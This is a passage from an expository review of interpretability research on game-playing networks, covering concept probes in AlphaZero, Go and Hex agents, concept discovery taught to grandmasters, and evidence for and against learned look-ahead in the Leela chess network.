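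Later dictionaries preserved the network's predictions well, with 99.3% to 99.6% agreement on its top moves at every layer. Their features were hardest to describe with short decision trees over game properties in the later layers, where Othello-GPT selects its legal moves. In a set of transcoders, the trees matched 58.1% of features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the sixth. For autoencoders, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. These percentages measure how many features have a simple description, so they are not comparable with the 9 out of 180 board properties that have a feature.

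Features can also suggest properties that nobody had probed for. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for features that mark stable discs, which no later move can flip, such as any disc in a corner. They found candidates mainly in layers 2 to 4, but the results varied between two training runs of the autoencoder. They acknowledge that the features may instead mark edges and corners. That is the more cautious interpretation, because Othello-GPT learned from random games and its training did not reward valuing stable discs as a strong player would.

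Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder as a basis for their measure of illegal moves. The best, a gated autoencoder, raised the measure's score for distinguishing legal and illegal moves from 68% to 75%. Some of the others did no better than the original activations.

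## Strategic concepts found in chess, Go and Hex networks

To choose a good move, a player must know where the pieces stand and also judge whether a king is safe, whether an extra pawn makes up for a badly placed bishop or, in Go, which of two surrounded groups will capture the other first. No program gives the true value of king safety, so researchers must use a substitute, such as a formula from an older chess engine or a human commentator's words, and the quality of that substitute limits how well their probes can measure the concept.

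### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, evaluates a position by combining hand-written scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other factors. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used these scores as concepts to look for in AlphaZero's network, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. AlphaZero's training included no human games, so any match with human concepts must come from the game itself and how the network learned it.

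For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe at every one of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its million training steps. Each layer has 16,384 activations. For a numerical concept, training chooses the probe's weights w and a constant b to minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where z is the vector of activations and c is the concept's value. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. The probe then has to rely on a few activations, which leaves it little room to work out the concept for itself.

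They scored probes for numerical concepts by r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, they split the test positions evenly between the two answers and rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. As baselines, they also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network.

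For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly from layer to layer and levelled off after about layer 10. In the longer 2021 preprint of the same study, McGrath and colleagues report that a probe could predict Stockfish's total score from layer 10 with an r² above 0.75 once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. By contrast, an opponent's threat of mate in one move became easier to detect all the way through the network.

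Other concepts, especially those about pawns, never scored well, but the network may still represent them. Suppose it uses a single activation, on the queen's square, to mark that the queen can be captured. The queen might stand on any of 64 squares, and a probe limited to a few weights may cover only the squares where queens are most often lost.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation v of a position. They fitted

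v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

at successive points in training, where the c's are concept values computed from the board. With only piece counts as inputs, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn (a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five) after 128,000 steps. With broader concepts, material began to predict the evaluation at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. This describes the network's output and not its workings. Extra material wins games, so any accurate evaluation will correlate with it, however the network arrives at that evaluation.

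Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, compared versions of AlphaZero by reading 100 games from each pairing before he saw the measurements. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it understood material. He judged the version at 64,000 steps better at king safety in unbalanced positions, and the one at 128,000 better at telling which attacks would succeed. The order in which he saw these skills appear fits the regression results.

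Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactical skill before positional skill. McGrath and colleagues tested this by starting games from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 in the sharp openings and 123 in the quiet ones. These results support Kramnik's suspicion weakly at best, because the quiet openings should have shown the larger gain in the later period if positional skill arrived later.

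### How well the labels fit

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its most extreme errors. In twelve of them, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a queen under attack because its search plays out the captures before applying the formula. Captures are not always played out before AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, and the network's activations seem to take the threat into account. The quantity the probe extracts from the network therefore differs somewhat from Stockfish's score.

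In well-trained AlphaZero networks, linear probes predicted Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance best at an early layer and much worse in later ones, so anyone who probed only the last layer would miss these concepts. The later layers may discard these quantities after using them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't recover. AlphaZero may also evaluate threats differently from Stockfish as it gets stronger.

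None of this establishes that AlphaZero uses the concepts, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They also explain that testing this by changing the board position is difficult, because changing one concept can change another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network responds to a queen that can be captured, and the queen is shielding its king from check. Moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check, so the researcher can't tell which change the network responded to. Editing the activations avoids this problem but, like ablation, can produce unnatural states.

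### Go terms from players' comments

Many Go concepts have no formula. *Sente*, for example, roughly means having the initiative, and players learn to recognise it from examples. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, therefore took their labels from human reviewers. They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, a site where volunteers commented on the games of weaker players. They then trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term.

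They probed two networks. One had learned by imitating 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, was much stronger and had been trained by self-play. They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a position whose comment contains the term higher than one whose comment does not, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
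| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | move that demands an answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Reviewers often leave an obvious threat unmentioned and discuss variations that nobody played, so the low score for *atari* does not mean that a strong Go network is poor at spotting threatened stones. When Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly from the board, probes for those patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the reviewers' words. The patterns were easiest to read in early layers and the words in later ones, which suggests that the later layers hold something closer to what a reviewer finds worth discussing.

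A word can also score highly without the networks having a concept of it. Tomlin and colleagues included ordinary English words as a control, and most were hard to predict, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all of the Go terms in the table. The word presumably appears in comments on certain kinds of position, and the same effect could explain part of a Go term's score.

### Testing concepts by behaviour in Hex

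In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Beginners learn early about the bridge, a pair of one player's stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent plays in one of the cells, the player can connect the stones by playing in the other. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) uses probes and behavioural tests to study concepts like this one in an AlphaZero agent that plays on a 9 by 9 board.

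Hex suits behavioural tests because a concept often requires a particular reply. A researcher can set up a position in which the game depends on a bridge, let the opponent play into it, and see whether the agent completes the connection. If a probe finds the bridge in the activations but the agent plays elsewhere, the agent has the information but fails to act on it. If the agent replies correctly, it behaves as the concept requires, though it may be following a local pattern without understanding why the connection matters. Win rates alone would not reveal such gaps. According to the paper, experts had already observed that AlphaZero uses recognisable concepts without mastering them.

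### Looking for concepts that people don't have

All of these probes start from a human idea, so they can't find anything new. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) starts from AlphaZero's search instead. In one of the paper's positions, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, although most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains why the search chose this continuation over the many others it examined.

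To find that concept, they run the network on the positions along the chosen line and along a rejected line, and record the activations z⁺ and z⁻ at each step t. They then look for a direction v that

minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … while keeping v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step.

At every step, the concept must be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one, and v should involve as few activations as possible. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring a minimum gap. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also add comparisons with lines that branch off later, which makes it less likely that a direction fits by chance. They take their starting positions from games in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, choose different moves.

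Schut and colleagues checked the approach on concepts that people had already labelled. For strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, the vectors satisfied the inequalities on 92% of new examples. Steering AlphaZero with a theme's vector also made it solve more puzzles on that theme, and more accurate vectors helped more. These directions therefore influence its choice of move. This test covered only labelled themes, so the result may not hold for the concepts that Schut and colleagues discovered without labels.

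Most of the candidate vectors were useless, often because they applied to a single position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues gathered positions that exemplify each concept and used them to train a student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities, tested it on new examples of the concept, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

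The remaining concepts also had to be new. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the main directions along which each set of activations varies. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of human directions did, for every number they tried. That removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. A concept that passes is rarer in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but strong players could still know it and seldom get to use it.

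### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's strongest players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, without any verbal explanation, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

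The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the puzzles before and after were different, so some of the change could come from their difficulty. Without a group that studied random AlphaZero positions, we also can't tell whether the players learned the specific concepts or something more general, for instance that AlphaZero tends to prefer a slow regrouping move to an obvious capture. The student networks improved on random positions after training on a single concept, though by less than on positions for that concept.

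The players' comments give a better idea of what they learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5 to provoke the pawn move h6, then retreats to e3. The grandmaster played the bishop to e3 at once. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player explained that the pawn on h6 gives White a target for a later pawn advance. Schut and colleagues add that the provocation makes a later queen sacrifice work. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept beforehand and two of four afterwards. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, as Schut and colleagues say, but combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice may be new.

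Another concept involved preferring space and active pieces to material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed the quiet queen move that followed it. In the final test, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because the opponent could defend an extra pawn in reply, but in AlphaZero's search the rook that defends it is misplaced. With this concept, the player could sometimes find the right move without having learned the idea behind it.

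Schut and colleagues became slightly more cautious in the version published in 2025, where they write that the results "suggest" an improvement. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a recent book excerpt on this work by the reporter Grace Huckins. Huckins thinks the players' comments point to some explicit understanding, but that it is difficult to judge how complete it was. The players' moves alone can't show how much they understood, since several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

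### Motifs found without looking inside the network

If players have to infer a concept from examples, nobody can check exactly what they inferred. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, avoid this by expressing each concept as a short program. In their method, BinProp, a language model writes functions that take a chess position and return true or false. They run each function on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions and keep it if it is true noticeably more often in the winning ones, unless it largely duplicates a better function. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. One of the less familiar functions they kept detects when the opponent's pieces are tied down to passive defence.

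To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp selects motifs that tend to appear after the better move and not after the worse one. Press and Golubev test these motifs on new positions that follow the better move, new positions that follow the worse move, and new positions where the player starts with the better move but later throws the advantage away. The third kind exposes motifs that distinguish the moves only by accident. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the two moves perfectly but still be true after Black has wasted the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three kinds of position.

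Motifs that the language model Claude Fable 5 proposed directly averaged 3.1%. With BinProp, its motifs averaged 29.6%, the best result of the eight models in the study. In Go, the same model improved from 15.9% to 31.4%. Even so, a typical motif is still a poor guide to why the engine prefers a move, because with eight positions of each kind, tossing a coin for every position would average about 35% on this measure. Some motifs do better, and choosing the best one from all eight models with hindsight gives 66%.

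Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval: 48.5% to 70.9%). When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time.

BinProp does not use a network's activations, and Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning. They compared BinProp with a method that looks inside a network by ranking 21 concept probes on Leela and having a language model write a commentary from the top five. For one knight move, the commentary pointed to a knight in the centre of the board, while BinProp combined king safety, attacking pressure and the balance of material. The probe-based commentaries averaged 5.1%. The test itself may explain part of the gap between them and BinProp, because Press and Golubev had to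 translate each commentary into code and gave it zero if the translation failed their checks.

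## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Some chess moves look bad until the player sees what follows. A sacrifice gives up material, so a network that evaluated moves only by material, king safety and similar concepts would tend to reject it. External search finds sacrifices by trying continuations, but Leela's network finds many of them in a single pass. In a 2024 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode *38.3*), Erik Jenner, who led research on Leela, described this ability as the starting point for that work.

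In the main example from Jenner and colleagues, Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and White's queen keeps the king off g8. White's only winning move is to give check with a knight on g6. Black has to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move works only because the rook can then reach h4, a square the knight never touches. In papers on chess networks, each player's turn counts as a separate move, so the rook's mate is the third move.

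### Choosing puzzles and altering boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three plies. Many of these can be solved with simple heuristics. To remove the easy ones, they used a smaller version of Leela, with 390,000 weights instead of 109 million. They dropped every puzzle in which this network assigned more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. They also required the full network to assign at least 50% to each of those moves, and the small one to assign at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total.

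The full network therefore solves every puzzle in the set. In their June 2024 preprint, Jenner and colleagues justified this selection by saying that there is no reason to expect a network that fails a puzzle to represent the best line. In the final version, they argue instead that a failing network might be following a wrong line, and that there are too many wrong lines to look for. The second reason is better because it doesn't assume that the best line is absent whenever the network fails. Sandmann and colleagues later found signs of look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

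The filters select positions with a forced line that the network finds, so the results can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The filters also favour sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection.

Activation patching also needs an altered board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it reduced the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% and lowered the small network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They then chose the remaining board that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

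In the example, the altered square is h6. A pawn there would stand between the rook on h4 and the king, so the knight sacrifice would no longer lead to mate. The pawn would not affect the knight, g6 or the capturing pawn, so a network that ignores the follow-up would probably react little. An extra black pawn attacking g6 would be a poor choice, because even the small network might then rate the knight move lower. By choosing changes that only the stronger network responds to, Jenner and colleagues made patching more likely to pick out whatever that network does beyond simple heuristics.

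They discarded changes that greatly improved the position for the side to move. If a change left the opponent's queen free to take, for example, the network would abandon the knight move simply because capturing the queen was better.

### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In the example, patching has the largest effect on h6 in the early layers, on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late layers. The effects on h6 and g6 are expected, because the two boards differ only on h6 and the policy head reads g6 directly when it scores the knight move. The policy head does not read h4 for that move, so information stored on h4 has to reach another square before it can affect the score.

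The same sequence appears on average across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land, then took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. This averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The comparison is strict because it uses whichever of the 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle, while the third-move square was chosen in advance.

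When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from White's moves, patching that square has little effect. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. Or erasing the opponent's best reply may not make White's first move look any worse, so the network wouldn't lower that move's score.

### How the information reaches the first move

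To find how information travels from h4 to g6, Jenner and colleagues patched the outputs of the network's 360 attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Like every head, it computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight is the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, that weight carries information from h4 to g6.

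Setting this one weight to zero lowers the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together has a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so it is remarkable that a single one can matter so much. But in most puzzles the effect is smaller, so the network must have other ways to connect the two moves.

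Other heads seem to compute the effects of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, spread fairly evenly through the layers. A rook head mostly connects squares on the same rank or file. These heads are useful for pieces already on the board, but they could also help with a piece that has yet to reach its square. If the network represents a rook on h4, its rook heads can pass on which squares that rook would attack.

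To test this, Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. In the example, they would block rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to d4, where the rook starts. The network could still represent the rook's move but not its consequences. They ran the test on puzzles with more than three plies, in which the third move has consequences left to work out. In 60% of them, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking information from a random square had little effect. If the intervention were just damaging the network in general, its effect would not depend so closely on the square and piece, so this is strong evidence that Leela uses what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached.

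A probe can also read the third move itself. Jenner and colleagues gave the probe the same form as an attention weight. If h(y) is the vector on a square y, and h(g6) the vector on the first move's landing square, the probe gives y the score

(U·h(y)) · (V·h(g6)) + c

where U and V are learned matrices that shrink each vector from 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction. After layer 12 it is correct in 92% of puzzles, against 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A second probe of the same kind predicts the square from which the piece comes. The 92% applies only to the filtered puzzles, where the line is nearly forced. In a quiet position with several reasonable replies, no probe could do so well, because the third move would depend on which reply the opponent chose.

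The same interventions affect the value head. For example, ablating L12H12 lowers the log-odds of a predicted win by 0.49. Information about the later moves therefore influences both Leela's evaluation of the position and its choice of move.

All these effects are weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the head's other 4,095 weights together. So this head's role seems tied to sacrifices, or at least to lines where the opponent replies by capturing the piece that just moved.

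### Looking further ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies the same network on longer lines and sorts the puzzles by where the moves land. Each digit in a puzzle's label stands for the square where a move lands, and each new square gets the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

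The labels show that L12H12 has a narrow role. It is the most important head in 112 puzzles, where patching its output lowers the log-odds of the winning move by 0.73 on average. In 123 puzzles no single head has a strong effect, so any look-ahead in those puzzles may be spread over many heads.

Among five-ply puzzles, patching the square of the fifth move has a large effect in 11223 puzzles, which contain two sacrifices in a row, and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures a piece that has just arrived. In the 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves, so it responds to the same arrangement of squares at the start of the line and two plies later. Cruz takes this as evidence of a general mechanism, although at least one type of puzzle, 12334, does not fit the rule. A second head, L12H17, does similar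 work and matters more in lines that do not end in checkmate, while L12H12 matters more in those that do.

Cruz reports that Leela processes information up to seven plies ahead, but the evidence for the seventh ply is weak. In a set of about 2,200 longer puzzles, patching the seventh move's square has a small effect, and a probe for that square does only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. The evidence for the third ply is strong, at least after a sacrifice, while the strength of the evidence for the fifth depends heavily on the type of line.

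Probes can also read the opponent's moves accurately, even though patching the squares where those moves land has little effect. Cruz suggests that the network uses this information less directly than information about its own moves. The network may also hardly use it. Probes read the opponent's second reply, at the fourth ply, less accurately than the player's own move at the fifth.

### Tracing a move through sparse features

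Jenner's team and Cruz had to decide in advance which squares and attention heads to test. Lin and colleagues instead used sparse features to map the computation behind a move in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained transcoders to stand in for the feed-forward layers, which process each square separately, and a sparse counterpart for the attention layers. In this counterpart, each feature takes one number from every square and adds these up using its own attention weights, so a researcher can see which squares made the feature active. Each layer has 16,384 features of each kind, and about 30 of each are active on any one square.

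The procedure for a given position and move is as follows:

1. Remove the contribution of each active feature in turn, and record how much the move's probability changes.
2. Keep the most influential features, 200 of them in the case studies.
3. Remove each of these again, and record how much the later ones change.
4. Draw a link wherever the change exceeds a tenth of the later feature's activation.

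Lin and colleagues call the result a reasoning pathway. The pathway for the knight sacrifice on g6 includes a feature on g6 for the h7 pawn, which can capture there, and a group of features on h4 for a rook attack. An attention feature in a late layer then carries information about the rook's attack from h4 to g6. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found using a different method, patching, on a different network, so their finding is less likely to be an accident of one method or network.

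In another position, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and the network responds with a knight move that guards the square. One feature in the pathway, on h7, represents that the knight can defend that square, and another carries this information to the square where the knight will land. The future event here is a threat by the opponent, which the patching experiments had barely detected. In a third position, the only move that keeps White's advantage is a knight sacrifice on e5, which BT4 ranks first with 42.7%. Lin and colleagues trace the choice to features for an opened file, a later queen check on f7 and a plausible reply by Black's queen. This account is less secure because it rests more on their reading of the features in one position than on tests of each step.

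The maps are also incomplete. The sparse layers account for at least 60% of the variation in the outputs they replace, and they do worst on attention in the middle layers. Some features have no clear meaning. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

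### One line or several

Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line of play, and they say explicitly that they did not test for search. A network that follows one line could check whether its top candidate move works and, if it doesn't, fall back on a move that looks safe. Unlike a program that searches, it would never find a strong alternative that also needs calculation.

Cruz looked for a second line in puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move also had to have a clear continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of more than 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. When both lines contained a sacrifice, the attention head L12H12 carried information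 back from the third move to the first within each line, without mixing the two lines.

This is reasonable evidence that Leela can represent two continuations at once, but weaker evidence that it compares them. If two moves share most of the probability, lowering the score of one raises the probability of the other, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The comparison may therefore happen only at the final step, when the policy head converts scores into probabilities.

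Lin and colleagues measured how separate the computations for different moves are. For the two highest-ranked moves in a position, they took the 100 most influential features for each and divided the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. Expressed as the number of shared features, the averages are roughly these:

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
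| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top move leads by at most 20 percentage points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Lin and colleagues also found that removing an earlier feature changes a later one much more if both belong to the same move's pathway. In positions where the network is confident, the average change is 67.1% within a pathway and 1.8% between pathways. They conclude that the network reasons about different moves in parallel.

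The policy head's design explains part of this separation, since it reads only a move's starting and landing squares. Lin and colleagues found that the influential features are concentrated on those two squares in the later layers. Two moves between different squares would therefore have mostly separate features even if the network had chosen them by simple heuristics. The figures for confident positions need particular care, because when the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%, and the network may have computed very little about it.

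The two studies are consistent with a network that works out a few candidate lines in parallel and scores each one. They do not show that the network uses the result of one line to decide what to examine next, as Monte Carlo tree search does at every visit. Even if Leela does this, it probably could not do so more than a few times in a single pass through 15 layers.

### Look-ahead or recognised patterns

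*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that none of the findings of Jenner and colleagues require look-ahead. A network could instead learn patterns that span several moves. For example, it might learn from many games that a knight sacrifice on g6 wins when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. At first it might play the sacrifice too often, but with more training it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black knight guards h4 or a bishop can drop back to block the file.

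Such a network would produce all three of the main results. It has to check h4 to determine whether the pattern applies, so patching h4 would change its move. Some attention head would have to carry the result of that check to g6. And since h4 is the critical square of the pattern, a probe could learn to identify it. The experiments establish that the network uses information about the third move's square, but not how it obtained that information. The two explanations differ in how well the network should generalise. A procedure that plays out moves and judges the result should also work for combinations unlike any in the training games, whereas a store of patterns should fail on them.

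p.b. therefore tested Leela on composed chess problems, which people design to be surprising and which seldom resemble positions from real games. Of 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, 1,895 met the conditions of having normal rules, a checked solution and only one winning move. Leela's policy head ranked the right first move highest in slightly more than half of them. If it had found those moves by seeing the win, its value head should have predicted a win too. But the average predicted probability of winning was only about 40% for the problems it solved, compared with about 30% for those it didn't. When White was far behind in material, the prediction fell almost to zero, even in problems that Leela had solved. Leela also did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, although calculation gets harder as the line gets longer.

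In a comment on p.b.'s post, a co-author of the paper replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may find many of the first moves because they look natural, without recognizing the tactic that makes them win. Jenner and colleagues had used the small network to filter out such puzzles, so that a correct move was better evidence that Leela had recognized the tactic. p.b. had considered the same filter but expected readers to object that it would select exactly the problems that networks are bad at.

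The reply is convincing about the composed problems. A correct first move there is poor evidence of look-ahead, so those problems reveal little about positions where the evidence is better. In the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, the value head does respond when they remove information about later moves. Ordinary puzzles also show a different pattern as mates get longer. Lin and colleagues report that BT4's accuracy on Lichess puzzles falls from 99.6% for mates in one to 89.0% for mates in three and 70.7% for mates in five. p.b. expected this from a network that calculates, but a network that recognises patterns might also do worse on longer mates, because long combinations are rarer in its training games.

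The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. p.b. accepts that the results are compatible with look-ahead occasionally helping, but rules out calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength. The paper's author thinks it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part, and expects most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns. They disagree about whether there is a sharp line between stored knowledge and search. p.b. thinks a network that had learned a real search algorithm would need less stored knowledge and start to discard it. The author sees a continuum between a table that lists a move for every position and a search that uses no heuristics, with Leela far from both ends.

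On that continuum, the best argument for look-ahead is that Leela reuses the same parts. One head matters a lot across thousands of puzzles with different pieces on different squares, which would be odd if Leela stored every tactic separately, as Othello-GPT seems to store many of its rules for flipping discs. Cruz's finding that the head handles similar patterns at different points in a line also supports reuse. But the head mostly helps with sacrifices and works best when they lead to mate, which is narrower than a procedure for playing out any line. Cruz also says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

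Evidence from a different kind of network leans towards patterns. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network with 23 million weights that imitates human players. It takes a chess rating as an extra input, so Litman could raise its skill from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. At each level, Litman ablated each of its 128 attention heads, recorded how much the raw score of a move changed, and calculated the average depth of the computation:

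average depth = sum of (layer × change) / sum of changes

For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. For similar moves by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. It also moved deeper for quiet moves and even for blunders. Blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a move doesn't explain the shift.

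A shift to deeper layers doesn't necessarily mean that the network is considering longer lines of moves. If higher ratings made it look further ahead, puzzles with longer solutions should show a larger shift. Litman compared the shift for each puzzle's solution with the shift for the best other move in the same position. The difference was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, which are too close to suggest a trend. For sacrifices, where Leela shows the clearest signs of look-ahead, the difference was 0.01 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

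A few specialised heads become more influential as the rating rises. One head in an early layer contributes about the same amount at every level, but two later heads become four to eight times as influential for knight forks and account for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500. One of these two connects valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could attack them and another piece at once. This looks more like better recognition of a tactic than longer calculation. However, Leela's training favoured look-ahead more than Maia-3's did, because Leela learned from the results of search while Maia-3 learned to predict human moves.

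A direct test would give Leela a task where it could still use its knowledge of how pieces move but not its knowledge of winning tactics. p.b. suggested retraining it on helpmates, problems in which Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. The paper's author expected Leela to learn these faster than a network trained from scratch, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition than search. Fast learning alone would therefore not settle the dispute. Researchers would also have to check whether the retrained network still used the same heads to connect later moves to the first.

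## Planning inside a network that solves Sokoban

The disagreement about Leela persists partly because nobody can yet work out its calculations from its weights. Researchers have made more progress with a network that plays Sokoban. It has about 1.3 million weights, far fewer than Leela, and stores its future moves on grids that match the board.

### The puzzle and the network

In the levels used in these studies, the player moves one square at a time around a walled 8 by 8 area and must push four boxes onto four targets. To push a box left, the player must stand on its right, and the square on its left must be free. A box in a corner can never leave it, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against the outer wall can only slide along it, so the level is lost unless that box can reach a target on the same side. A push can also block the only corridor to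 another box. The harm may not be apparent until many moves later, so a player who takes each box to the nearest target will often get stuck.

*SokoBench* (2026), a test of planning in language models, points out that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete on boards of unlimited size. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

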